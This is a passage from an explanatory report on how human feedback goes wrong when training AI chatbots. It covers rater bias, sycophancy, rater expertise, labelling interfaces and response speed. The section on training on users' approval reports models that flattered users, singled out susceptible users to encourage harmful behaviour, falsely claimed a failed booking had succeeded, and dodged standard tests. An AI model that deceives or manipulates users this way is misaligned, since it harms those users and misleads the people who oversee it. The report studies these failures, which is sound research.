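In the ideal solution described earlier, tuning gives each answer a weight of exp(r/λ), where r is its reward and λ, as before, is the strength of the penalty. Let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree with the false belief. Tuning then changes that share by

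`p(1 - p)(W_A - W_C)/W`

W_A is the average weight of the agreeing answers, W_C is the average weight of the correcting answers, and W is the average weight of all answers. Agreement grows whenever W_A is greater than W_C.

Suppose agreeing answers score 0.1 higher than correcting ones and λ is 0.05. Tuning then multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 7.4. If the original model agreed 30% of the time, the tuned model agrees 76% of the time. If the original model agreed only 1% of the time, the tuned model agrees about 7% of the time, so a model that already corrects a misconception almost every time has some protection from biased raters.

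Light tuning makes whichever kind of answer has the higher average reward more common, but heavy tuning can do the opposite. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.3, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 1. Correcting answers have the higher average, so light tuning (λ = 1) makes them more common. Under heavier tuning (λ = 0.2), the few agreeing answers that score 1 get so much weight that agreeing answers become more common instead. A developer who tests a lightly tuned model can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a heavily tuned one.

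Raters' bias enters when they compare an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user. Including users on both sides of a disputed question does not cancel this bias, because raters may favour agreement with whatever each user believes. The reward model then learns to score agreement itself highly.

The analysis assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, which no developer achieves. But Shapira and colleagues' tests support the predicted direction. Besides the best-of-N results, they found that a public model agreed with false beliefs more often after RLHF than before.

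They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since an outside rater may not share the writer's misconception. Nobody has tested this directly. If it is right, a chatbot's own users are an especially risky source of training labels.

### Training on users' approval

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that was partly trained on such labels. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

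The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model based on the users' response. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that the new reward had trained the model to get, so a good result was weak evidence that the model had improved.

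Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, already had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy. It is unclear how much the clicks alone contributed to the episode, because OpenAI released several changes together and gave no figures for each. Fortune also describes a hacker's claim that the model's hidden instructions had encouraged the flattery, based on comparing the instructions before and after the withdrawal. OpenAI had rewritten them in between as a quick fix, so a difference is only weak evidence that the original instructions encouraged flattery.

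A test at Meta isolates the effect of user approval better. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a "Love" (heart) reaction. They then tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, varying only the weight given to this prediction, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

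Giving Love reactions a small weight in training raised them by 9.7% compared with the version that ignored them, and a larger weight raised them by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores from separate reward models fell in both cases, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The replies also became more bubbly. Users had often given Love reactions to end a conversation warmly, and with too much optimisation the chatbot learned to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

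Love reactions contain useful information. New users who gave them more often were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of Love reactions, but this shows only that the model predicted approval well. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals, because users rarely react to a refusal with Love.

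### Singling out susceptible users

Averaging feedback across users protects them only if the chatbot treats everyone alike. Suppose that when a chatbot encourages a harmful habit, 98 of 100 users dislike it and two reward it. A chatbot that gives everyone the same advice gets the most approval by discouraging the habit. A chatbot that can recognise those two users gets more by encouraging the habit in them and discouraging it in everyone else.

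Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn this strategy through training. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on approval from simulated users. When only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from background details, such as signs of dependence on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave the other users appropriate advice.

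In another simulation, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped. The first model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

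Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity hardly detected the changes. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original. Adding ordinary safety data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Harmful behaviour also increased in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how common such users are. Its contribution is to show how a model can target particular raters. A model trained on contracted raters usually has no information about who will judge an answer, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that many raters share. When raters write their own prompts, the prompts reveal something about them, and the model can use this to exploit less common weaknesses too.

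### Evidence from deployed chatbots

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to flag real users' conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case, which could distort the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations analysed. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

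Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes preferred the answer with more potential for distortion and did not reliably discourage such answers. The share of rated conversations that were flagged rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This rise could reflect a change in who leaves feedback or in how much users trust AI, so we cannot conclude that training on approval caused it.

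Evidence from deployed systems therefore covers most of the loop. Users approve of some harmful answers, a reward model can reproduce that preference, and Meta's randomised test shows that training on approval changes a chatbot's behaviour. This evidence doesn't show that people become worse at spotting mistakes in the trained model's answers. The direct measurements of that effect come from Wen and colleagues' study of two small models, which has the flaws that Chandna and colleagues identified.

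### Breaking the loop

The most reliable remedy is to base the reward on better information about correctness. Wen and colleagues' models improved when the reward depended on correct answers, and in Chandna and colleagues' version, accuracy rose once the reward model could read the story. Human raters likewise need enough time, knowledge and source material to check a claim.

Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction for sycophancy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing on a given prompt is λ × log(W_A/W_C). In the first example above, that is 0.05 × log(7.4), or 0.1, which cancels the agreeing answers' advantage. They proved that this changes the tuned model as little as possible, but they have not tested it in training. The correction also requires software that recognises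 a false belief and agreement with it, and a model may learn to exploit that software's mistakes during training.

Developers can also judge the finished model by a measure they did not use as a reward in training. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let testers' concerns block a release even when users' ratings are good. Williams and colleagues' model behaved badly only with the users who had rewarded it for bad behavior, which suggests that such tests must include conversations like those in training.

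## Raters who know less than the task requires

A rater who has never studied pharmacology may be alert, unhurried and wary of flattery, and still not know whether ibuprofen is safe to take with another drug. Some raters in this position guess, which adds random error. Others judge by form and pick the more confident or longer answer, which adds systematic error. A rater who has to accept or reject a single answer may also trust it, reasoning that the model is usually right. This raises the false positive rate, because the rater approves wrong answers along with right ones.

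### How far a majority vote helps

Suppose five raters judge each pair of answers, and each independently has a 60% chance of picking the better one. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

`10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68`

The 10 and the 5 are the number of ways to choose which three raters are right and which four are right, respectively. For the misleading item, where each rater has a 40% chance of being right, the majority has a 32% chance. With 25 raters, the two majority figures move further apart, to 85% and 15%.

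Most sets of questions mix items that raters usually get right with misleading items that they usually get wrong. Suppose raters have a 40% chance of being right on a fifth of the items and a 65% chance on the rest, so that each rater still averages 60%. A majority of five is right about 68% of the time, the same as if the chance were 60% on every item. But as the number of raters grows, accuracy levels off at about 80%, because the majority vote of a large group is wrong on nearly every misleading item. A developer who knew only the 60% average would expect a large enough group to get almost everything right.

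For Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked 475 crowdworkers to research whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five ratings was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters' errors had been independent and every sentence equally hard, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the number of ratings varied and ties counted as "inaccurate", but it suggests that the same sentences misled many raters.

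### Non-experts and experts on the same answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians graded answers that GPT-3, an early language model, gave to patients' questions. About 100 members of the public then judged a sample without knowing who had written the answers. They called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. That gives them an ability of about 0.5 on the signal detection scale, compared with 1.7 for the able raters in the earlier example.

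The real gap may be smaller, because the physicians who graded the answers knew that AI had written them. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source graded the AI answers well below doctors' answers, while a different group who did not graded the two about equally. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been better than their grades suggested.

Lay people did much better in *But it sounded confident*, which tested chatbot advice on common complaints. Between 79% and 87% of participants agreed that accurate advice about chest pain was accurate, while only 27% agreed that inaccurate advice was. For a rash, the figures were 65–86% and 22%. These results imply an ability of about 1.5. It may have helped that many adults know chest pain can be an emergency.

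Cancer patients were also selective in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*. They trusted a chatbot's educational replies about as much as physicians' replies, but on medical decisions they rated 12% of the chatbot's replies and 50% of the physicians' "mostly trustworthy". People without medical training are therefore less reliable on some medical questions than on others.

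Clarity can also mislead a lay rater. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that the ChatGPT answers physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. With Gemini, however, lay people trusted the more accurate answers more. The study had only ten lay people and five physicians, so neither result is firm.

Non-experts can miss a fault even when it is written in plain words. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), Chi, Ganesan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or sought advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a therapist. The "friend" replies agreed more often with the user's view of what had happened and who was to blame, and less often suggested another way to see it. Lay raters still found the versions similarly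 helpful.

Chi and colleagues also had lay raters look for this agreement directly. Their majority vote caught only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both marked. Agreement is not always a mistake, since the user may be right, but preference labels from these lay raters would hardly distinguish a reply that reinforces a grievance from one that questions it.

General experience in a field may not be enough either. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition a program's result must meet. The programmers recognised 74% of correct assertions as correct but only 49% of wrong ones as wrong, and felt equally confident about both. Neither programming experience nor skill in the language predicted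 accuracy.

One function in the study returned the items two lists had in common. The wrong assertion about it failed when an item appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of the people who saw the assertion noticed the error. If five such people voted, the majority would be right less than 1% of the time. Only a small group judged each assertion, so the 10% is imprecise, but most of this group clearly missed the same error.

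Faults that take expertise to spot are often omissions. *LegalScope* (2026) describes fluent AI answers about Chinese legal cases. These answers cited plausible rules but applied a rule too broadly, ignored a condition or added facts that were not in the case. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used criteria written by physicians to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the summaries lost. A rater who does not know that an answer should include a warning has no reason to notice that it is missing.

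In the same study, finding errors depended heavily on knowing what to look for. A general check found no incorrect information in 93.4% of the health summaries. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the summaries for those questions contained that claim.

### Expert disagreement and error

Experts often disagree about which answers contain mistakes. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three doctors independently judged the same 70 ChatGPT answers to hospital staff's questions about medicines. The doctor with one year of experience found errors in 46% of the answers, the doctor with four years in 33%, and the specialist with 23 years in 56%. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.49, well below the usual minimum of 0.67. The specialist may have found more real errors or applied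 a stricter standard. Experts who disagree about errors can still agree on which answer is better, since all three doctors preferred the answers written by physicians.

Two lawyers in the *LegalScope* study agreed more on whether a citation was relevant (kappa 0.68) than on whether an argument was valid (0.56). Their scores correlated at 0.84 when averaged over ten answers per model. Much of their disagreement therefore averaged out, but the correlation would not reveal a bias that both lawyers shared.

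Experts also skip checks. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten scientists carefully compared an AI system's answers with the research papers it had used, but only one set out to check the citations. The others noticed wrong ones by chance. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared people and models at finding faults in research papers. GPT-5 found three errors in the presentation of results that the human evaluator had missed, but missed three of the four that the evaluator had found.

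Answer keys written by experts can also contain mistakes. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by specialists to test advanced AI. It found published evidence against about 29% of the official answers. The exam's makers later estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a similar subset. The exam's reviewers did not have to verify an author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. When an official answer is wrong, a rater who gets the question right appears to have made a mistake, so some of the measured gap between non-experts and experts may come from the experts' mistakes.

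### Sandwiching experiments

Developers want to know whether non-experts can supervise a model that knows more than they do. In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching, so named because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts supervise the model with whatever help the researchers want to test, and the experts only judge the results at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure of success as the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve.

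In an early test, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants may have succeeded by answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This works only while people know things that the model does not.

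Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know: law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first experiment, 192 people were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning a model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers were not clearly more accurate overall, but they did better than the others when the model was wrong.

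In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of the freelancers also had a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten other people, who had only a search engine, were also right 73% of the time, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

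The research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. They seem to have taken support for any claim in the answer as support for its conclusion. This happened even in a group that earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of supervision in such experiments. A person who always agreed with the model would have scored 75% and caught none of its mistakes. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same person would score 95%. A better measure is how often people are right when the model is wrong.

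### AI-written critiques and other help

Another AI model can help by pointing out possible mistakes for a rater to check. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws. OpenAI's CriticGPT, introduced in 2024, caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. But it reported some bugs that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, but Jain and colleagues note that the combination did not outperform the model by itself.

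Jain and colleagues' fact-checking model was right about 87.7% of the Gemini sentences, more than the human majority. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right about 60.5%, while people were right about 71.3%. Using the human majority for those sentences and the model for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Search results and quoted evidence raised people's individual accuracy in judging the 280 difficult sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the model was right, people who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. But they did significantly worse than unaided people when the model was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Evidence alone helped less when the model was right (79.3%) but did no harm when it was wrong. With evidence alone, people and the model combined reached 91.3% accuracy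 on the full set.

The benefit did not last into a later round, when unaided raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped raters with the difficult sentences, and seeing the reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores together made them less accurate. Practice probably explains the higher unaided accuracy, although better raters may also have been more likely to return.

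In Kaufman and colleagues' study, comments describing the assertion in plain English did not make programmers more accurate. Programmers who saw incomplete comments were less accurate than those who saw exact ones, yet more confident than those who saw none. Expertise may not protect people from this influence. Li, Treude and Turel (2025) found in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* that comments in AI-written code affected how much of the code 173 programmers adopted, whatever their expertise.

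### Pre-filled labels

Some labelling tools fill in an AI model's label and ask a person to confirm or correct it. Anchoring can keep people's judgments close to the first value they see, and automation bias can lead them to accept a machine's output without looking hard enough for reasons to doubt it.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label the themes in quotes from community conversations, some with GPT-4's suggestions and some without. In the main experiment, the quotes were about COVID-19 and five people labelled each one. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had assigned. Among groups that saw GPT-4's labels first, the figure was 81–87%. All five agreed 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when the labels were already highlighted.

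The usual checks would not have revealed a problem. With suggestions, people failed the hidden comprehension questions about as often as without them, worked no faster, and felt more confident. Schroeder and colleagues had no gold labels, so they could not rule out that some suggestions corrected real oversights. But the labels were no longer independent evidence about the model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers graded it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

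Pre-filled labels can improve each rater's accuracy and still make the majority worse. Suppose raters are right 75% of the time on their own, with independent errors, and the AI is right 85% of the time. If raters accept the AI's label without checking in half of cases and judge for themselves in the other half, the results are:

| | One rater | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 75% | 90% |
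| With suggestion, AI right | 88% | 98% |
| With suggestion, AI wrong | 38% | 28% |
| With suggestion, overall | 80% | 88% |

With the AI's suggestions, each rater's accuracy rises by five percentage points, but the accuracy of the majority vote falls by two because all five raters now tend to make the AI's mistakes. If the raters' own errors were already correlated, voting would correct fewer of them even without the suggestions, so the suggestions might help overall.

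### Answers that no expert can judge quickly

An AI system can write a proof or a program so long that even a specialist would need weeks to check it. Software can check some of these answers. It can verify every step of a proof written in the formal language of a proof checker such as Lean, however long the proof is. It can also run a program against a set of tests, but a wrong program may pass them, as some passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote in Wen and colleagues' study.

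A person still has to decide whether a mechanical check tests the right thing. A proof checker can confirm that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. In a programming example from Kaufman and colleagues, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. An AI-written assertion meant to check the function's result ignored pairs of equal numbers, so it would reject the correct result for a list whose only close pair was two 3s. Fewer than one in five programmers recognised that the assertion they saw for this function was wrong, even though it was only one line long.

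Legal strategies, treatment plans and research proposals are hard to judge by their results, which may take years to appear, and a good plan can fail through bad luck. Experts can verify the citations and calculations in a proposal, but they must use their judgment to decide whether the plan is sound.

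## Screen layout, question order and rating scales

Even a knowledgeable rater's answer can depend on how the developer asks for it. In surveys, people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, cite this example and note that such effects are stronger for opinions than for facts. Raters on a project usually use the same interface, so if it biases their judgments in one direction, the error is systematic and need not lower their agreement with each other.

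### Five layouts for the same tweets

Kern and colleagues tested five screen layouts with 917 people in the United States, assigning each person one layout at random. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000, judging whether each contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples. In every layout, three people labelled each tweet.

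| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels and "neither" on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

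The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes fewer clicks. Raters may have satisficed, ticking one box and moving on when both applied. Seeing the two categories together may also have made raters think too hard about the difference. The hate-speech button always came first, and Kern and colleagues say they should have included a sixth layout with the buttons reversed.

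The last two layouts mix the effect of order with that of fatigue. In the fourth layout, raters reached the question about offensive language only after judging all their tweets for hate speech. By then they were more tired, had seen every tweet before and had been thinking about hate speech. The share of tweets they labelled offensive was 4.6 percentage points lower than among raters who answered that question first. Any of these three changes could explain the difference.

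The two layouts that alternate the questions offer a rough check on whether fatigue or repetition caused the drop, because both questions come up throughout the session. In those layouts, asking about offensive language second instead of first made a difference of only 0.3 points. This suggests fatigue or repetition, but answering one question 50 times in a row may influence answers to the other question more than answering it once. A cleaner test would give some raters an unrelated task of the same length before the question about offensive language. If their labels fell by as much, fatigue would be enough to explain the drop.

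Kern and colleagues then used BERT, an early language model, to train classifiers on each set of labels. On test labels pooled from all five layouts, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on tweets with the label and accuracy on tweets without it) ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The model trained on labels from the single screen performed worst for offensive language.

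Kern and colleagues compared the models' predictions using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa. On offensive language, the models trained on labels from the other four layouts agreed closely with one another (0.86 to 0.90) but less well with the single-screen model (0.68 to 0.75), so the effect of that layout persisted after training. On hate speech, the majority labels from different layouts agreed poorly (0.48 to 0.60), but the models trained on them agreed much better (0.75 to 0.84). Much of the disagreement over hate speech was therefore probably random, and training averaged it out. Some of it would have occurred even with identical layouts, because each layout had different annotators.

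The effect of screen layout can change direction between experiments, so a developer can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues summarise, moving from one screen to two lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive from 40.0% to about 35%. In Kern and colleagues' own experiment, the same change raised the share by about seven percentage points.

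### Wording and instructions

Small changes to a question can alter what raters judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared two routes taken by a vehicle in a simple delivery game. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The last two questions can have different answers, since buying a lottery ticket may be a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

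Asking about immediate outcomes made people's choices follow the points scored on each route slightly more closely, but asking about decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random jumps, a question meant to steer people towards one way of judging moved them significantly towards another. Each group had only nine or ten people, so the size of these effects is uncertain. In a larger experiment, with about 40 people per group, displaying a score beside each route made choices follow that score more closely, although nobody told participants to use it.

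Raters' beliefs about the AI system can also affect their feedback. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who thinks the AI drives perfectly may prefer the cliff road, and an imperfect AI trained on that preference may drive off the cliff. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that simple interventions changed people's beliefs about a system's abilities, and that those beliefs significantly affected their preferences. A sentence in the instructions about the model's abilities could therefore change the labels.

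Earlier questions also influence later ones. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers who checked answers against a list of error types also gave overall scores. Their scores followed the errors they found more closely than did scores from people who had not seen the list. Such a list can improve scores if it draws attention to false statements that raters would otherwise overlook. But if missing safety warnings are not on the list, raters may give them too little weight.

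### Scores and comparisons

A developer can ask raters to score each answer separately or to choose between two. Comparisons are less affected by shifts in a rater's standards over time, but they draw attention to whatever differs most visibly between the answers.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both scores from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for 500 pairs of answers. When they converted the scores into a winner or a tie, the result matched the direct comparison in only 40.6% of pairs, which is a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.11. In most of the mismatches, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The two methods picked the same winner in 27.3% of pairs and opposite winners in 14.2%, so when both gave a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time. Some of the mismatch may be ordinary disagreement between people, since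 Bansal and colleagues collected the scores and comparisons independently.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, reduced that problem by giving the same people both tasks. Thirty-three graduate students judged 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, with two students per pair. Each student scored the answers one at a time and compared them in pairs, doing the two tasks at different times and in a different order. A student's scores and comparisons agreed on which answer was better 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50.

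Students agreed with each other about equally well whether Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out the winner from their scores (kappa 0.38) or the students chose it directly (0.40). But only about a quarter of the pairs that divided students sharply in one format also did so in the other. The labels changed again when language models did the rating. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends largely on the task format and the choice of raters, and that very few items are ambiguous under all conditions.

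The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. With only two people per pair, chance strongly influences which pairs show sharp disagreement. Repeating the same format would have produced a partly different set of these pairs, and Dsouza and Kovatchev did not measure how different. Raters change their minds even when the format stays the same. In the earlier study, they agreed with their own judgments 68% of the time after three days.

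Scores and comparisons can also look more consistent than they would if raters gave them independently. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score two answers and then say which was better in the same task. The strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Averaging over several raters raised the correlation by removing some random error, but raters may also have chosen the answer they had just scored higher in order to be consistent.

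Neither ratings nor comparisons are clearly better for training reward models. Wang and colleagues trained models on both kinds of label for the same answers. On RewardBench, the model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 out of 100 and the one trained on plain comparisons scored 91.5. Giving strong preferences more weight raised the comparison model's score to 92.7. The best model used both kinds of label and scored 94.1.

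The format used to evaluate answers can also affect which model appears to have improved more. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to select a chatbot's best answers. When people compared the selected answers with a reference model's, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored each answer on its own, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who evaluated only with comparisons would see a large advantage for training on comparisons that scoring does not show.

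### Ties and forced choices

Wang and colleagues gave raters no option to call two answers equally good, so that raters would look harder for small differences. This seems to have uncovered some real preferences. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still had a consistent winner in the comparison.

Forcing a choice can also create a preference where none exists. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair is longer. In 70 pairs one answer is clearly better, and in half of these it is the longer one. In the other 30, the two answers are equally good. If raters have to choose and pick the longer answer in 70% of the equal pairs, longer answers win 56 of the 100 comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gives length a score advantage of 0.24. If raters could declare ties and the developer left the ties out, the advantage would be zero.

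Wang and colleagues removed many of the doubtful cases afterwards. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair, then dropped the pairs with widely spread labels and the 22% whose average preference rounded to zero. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88. But discarding labels that disagree raises agreement whether or not those labels were wrong. This filtering also cannot remove pairs where all the raters broke a tie the same way.

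A tie option gives raters an easy way to avoid a difficult comparison. It is also ambiguous unless the interface separates "equally good" from "equally bad" and "I can't tell". In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, people still picked a winner in 53% of the cases where both answers contained made-up information, and AI judges did so in 87%. The preference label from such a pair records only which answer was preferred, so anyone using the label can't tell from it that both answers contained made-up information.

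### Position and preceding items

Raters might favour an answer because of where it appears on the screen. In Wang and colleagues' data, the second answer won 41.6% of comparisons and the first won 36.5%. Raters may have favoured the answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Second answers also tended to get higher helpfulness scores, but raters could see both answers when they gave those scores, so position could have affected the scores too.

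Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment separates the two explanations better. The first answer won 43% to 37%, but the answers shown first also scored higher when students rated them individually, so the imbalance probably reflects quality. *PARIKSHA* repeated 10% of comparisons with the answers swapped, and people's choices were more than 90% consistent on average. Position seems to influence people only slightly, and randomising it turns the remaining effect into random error. The error becomes systematic if a developer always places the new model's answer on the same side.

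Judgments also depend on what the rater has just seen. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, by Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, found evidence of this in three datasets. A poor item can make the next one look better by contrast or drag its score down. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), a rater reported becoming more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts and scoring the next ones as less subjective than usual. Showing each rater the items in a different random order makes these effects fall on different items and largely average out, whereas using the same order for everyone produces errors that raters share.

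### How fast an answer appears

The French government runs a website called compar:IA, where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, suspect that, besides quality, the votes depend on the style of the answers, the speed of the models and whether visitors read both answers carefully. They think faster answers may seem more fluent or reliable.

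*Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found the opposite for answers that appear all at once. From March 2026, to save money, the website randomly reused some stored answers when a model had already answered the same prompt. Stored answers filled the screen in a median of 0.3 seconds, while new ones took 4.3 seconds and appeared piece by piece as the model wrote them. Among answers to the same prompt, instant delivery lowered the chance of winning a vote by 25.8 percentage points, excluding ties.

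Chen and colleagues also followed 265 texts that visitors had voted on in both forms. These texts won 57% of their votes when visitors watched them being written and 29% when they appeared all at once, a difference of about 1.2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. Visitors explained their choices in terms of content, calling the instant answers "complete" less often and "superficial" and "incorrect" more often.

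People may give credit for work they can see, or may find text easier to follow as it appears. The results fit either explanation. Contrast with the other answer also contributed. The instant answer's thumbs-up rate fell by 3.0 points when the other answer was still being written, but by only 1.4 points when both appeared at once. The ten most frequent prompts supplied 62% of the answers in the experiment, and many were short questions or school exercises, so the effect may differ for other requests.

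When visitors watched answers being written, speed made no clear difference to their votes. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of waiting from slowdowns caused by congestion, and found that doubling the time changed an answer's chance of winning by somewhere between −5.4 and +1.4 points. Longer waits did make visitors less likely to ask a second question. In *Copilot Arena* (2025), programmers also became less likely to accept either of two suggested pieces of code as the delay grew. A slow system can therefore reduce the amount of feedback without clearly changing which answer wins.

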